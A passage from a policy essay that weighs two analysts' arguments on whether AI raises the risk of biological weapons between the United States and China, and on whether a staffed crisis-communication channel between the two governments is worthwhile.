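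Lewis is less convincing on the weapons themselves. He argues that AI makes sophisticated biological weapons easier to design, but that there are still reasons not to use them because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. That is true of many biological weapons. But his claim that almost nobody has ever used one overlooks the Japanese army's biological attacks on Chinese civilians during the Second World War. Chinese officials probably remember those attacks when they consider what a rival might do.

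### Why Paxton wants talks anyway

Nathan Paxton of NTI agrees that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable. He draws a different conclusion because he thinks states seek weapons for many reasons besides their usefulness in battle, including security, prestige and the ambitions of their agencies. Leaders' beliefs about a rival can change those motives even if no AI model has made a weapon easier to build.

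American politicians and executives say publicly that they want to keep China away from the best AI, while some prominent figures warn that the technology might end humanity. Paxton argues that Chinese leaders who hear both messages could see their exclusion as a threat, despite any assurances. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about each other and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Fear of American AI could therefore change how Chinese officials judge American intentions on biological weapons.

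The result could be a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another. China might expand its research on dangerous pathogens to protect itself. Much of that work would look the same from outside as preparation for an attack, so the United States might expand its own research, and each government would then have new evidence for its original fear. Talks could interrupt this cycle even if neither side agreed to limits, because officials could ask about alarming activity before responding to it.

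Past mistakes make this plausible. Lewis mentions the 1998 American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link the plant to weapons production. Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors told them the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme after renouncing it, and the Soviet programme grew enormously in those years. However, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and attended its meetings throughout, and this contact did not correct the mistake or expose the Soviet programme.

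Paxton's argument is weakest where it moves from general fear to this particular weapon. A Chinese government worried about American AI has more obvious responses, such as building more chips, better models and more missiles. Paxton describes what could happen and does not claim it is already happening.

### Evidence that would favour each view

Events over the next year or two could test much of Lewis's argument. It would look stronger if the channel still had no staff in mid-2027, if one government learned from the press about an incident that the other should have reported, or if negotiators kept proposing rules that bound only the other side. It would look weaker if the two governments agreed on even a short list of biological incidents to report, because they would have done so without first going through a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

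Paxton's argument is harder to test because governments would hold the evidence. The best support would be documents or testimony showing that officials expanded biological work because of what they believed about a rival's AI. Higher spending alone would not be enough. Arnold and Mauroni observe that the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare, which fits his account but fits equally well with a military that has its own reasons for wanting such weapons. If that rethinking began well before the current rivalry over AI, it would weaken his argument. The dual-use cases that Anthropic published in September do not help much, since they show what some scientists asked a model to do and not why their governments might want it. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet programme only from defectors, so an answer could take decades.

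Officials can staff the channel without first deciding who is right. Lewis objects to a formal agreement, but a duty officer with a list of reportable events commits neither country to limiting anything. For the cost of a small office, the two governments would have someone who could help prevent a dangerous mistake if Paxton is right. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could name the two offices and confirm that the channel covers biological and chemical dangers, whichever country built the model.
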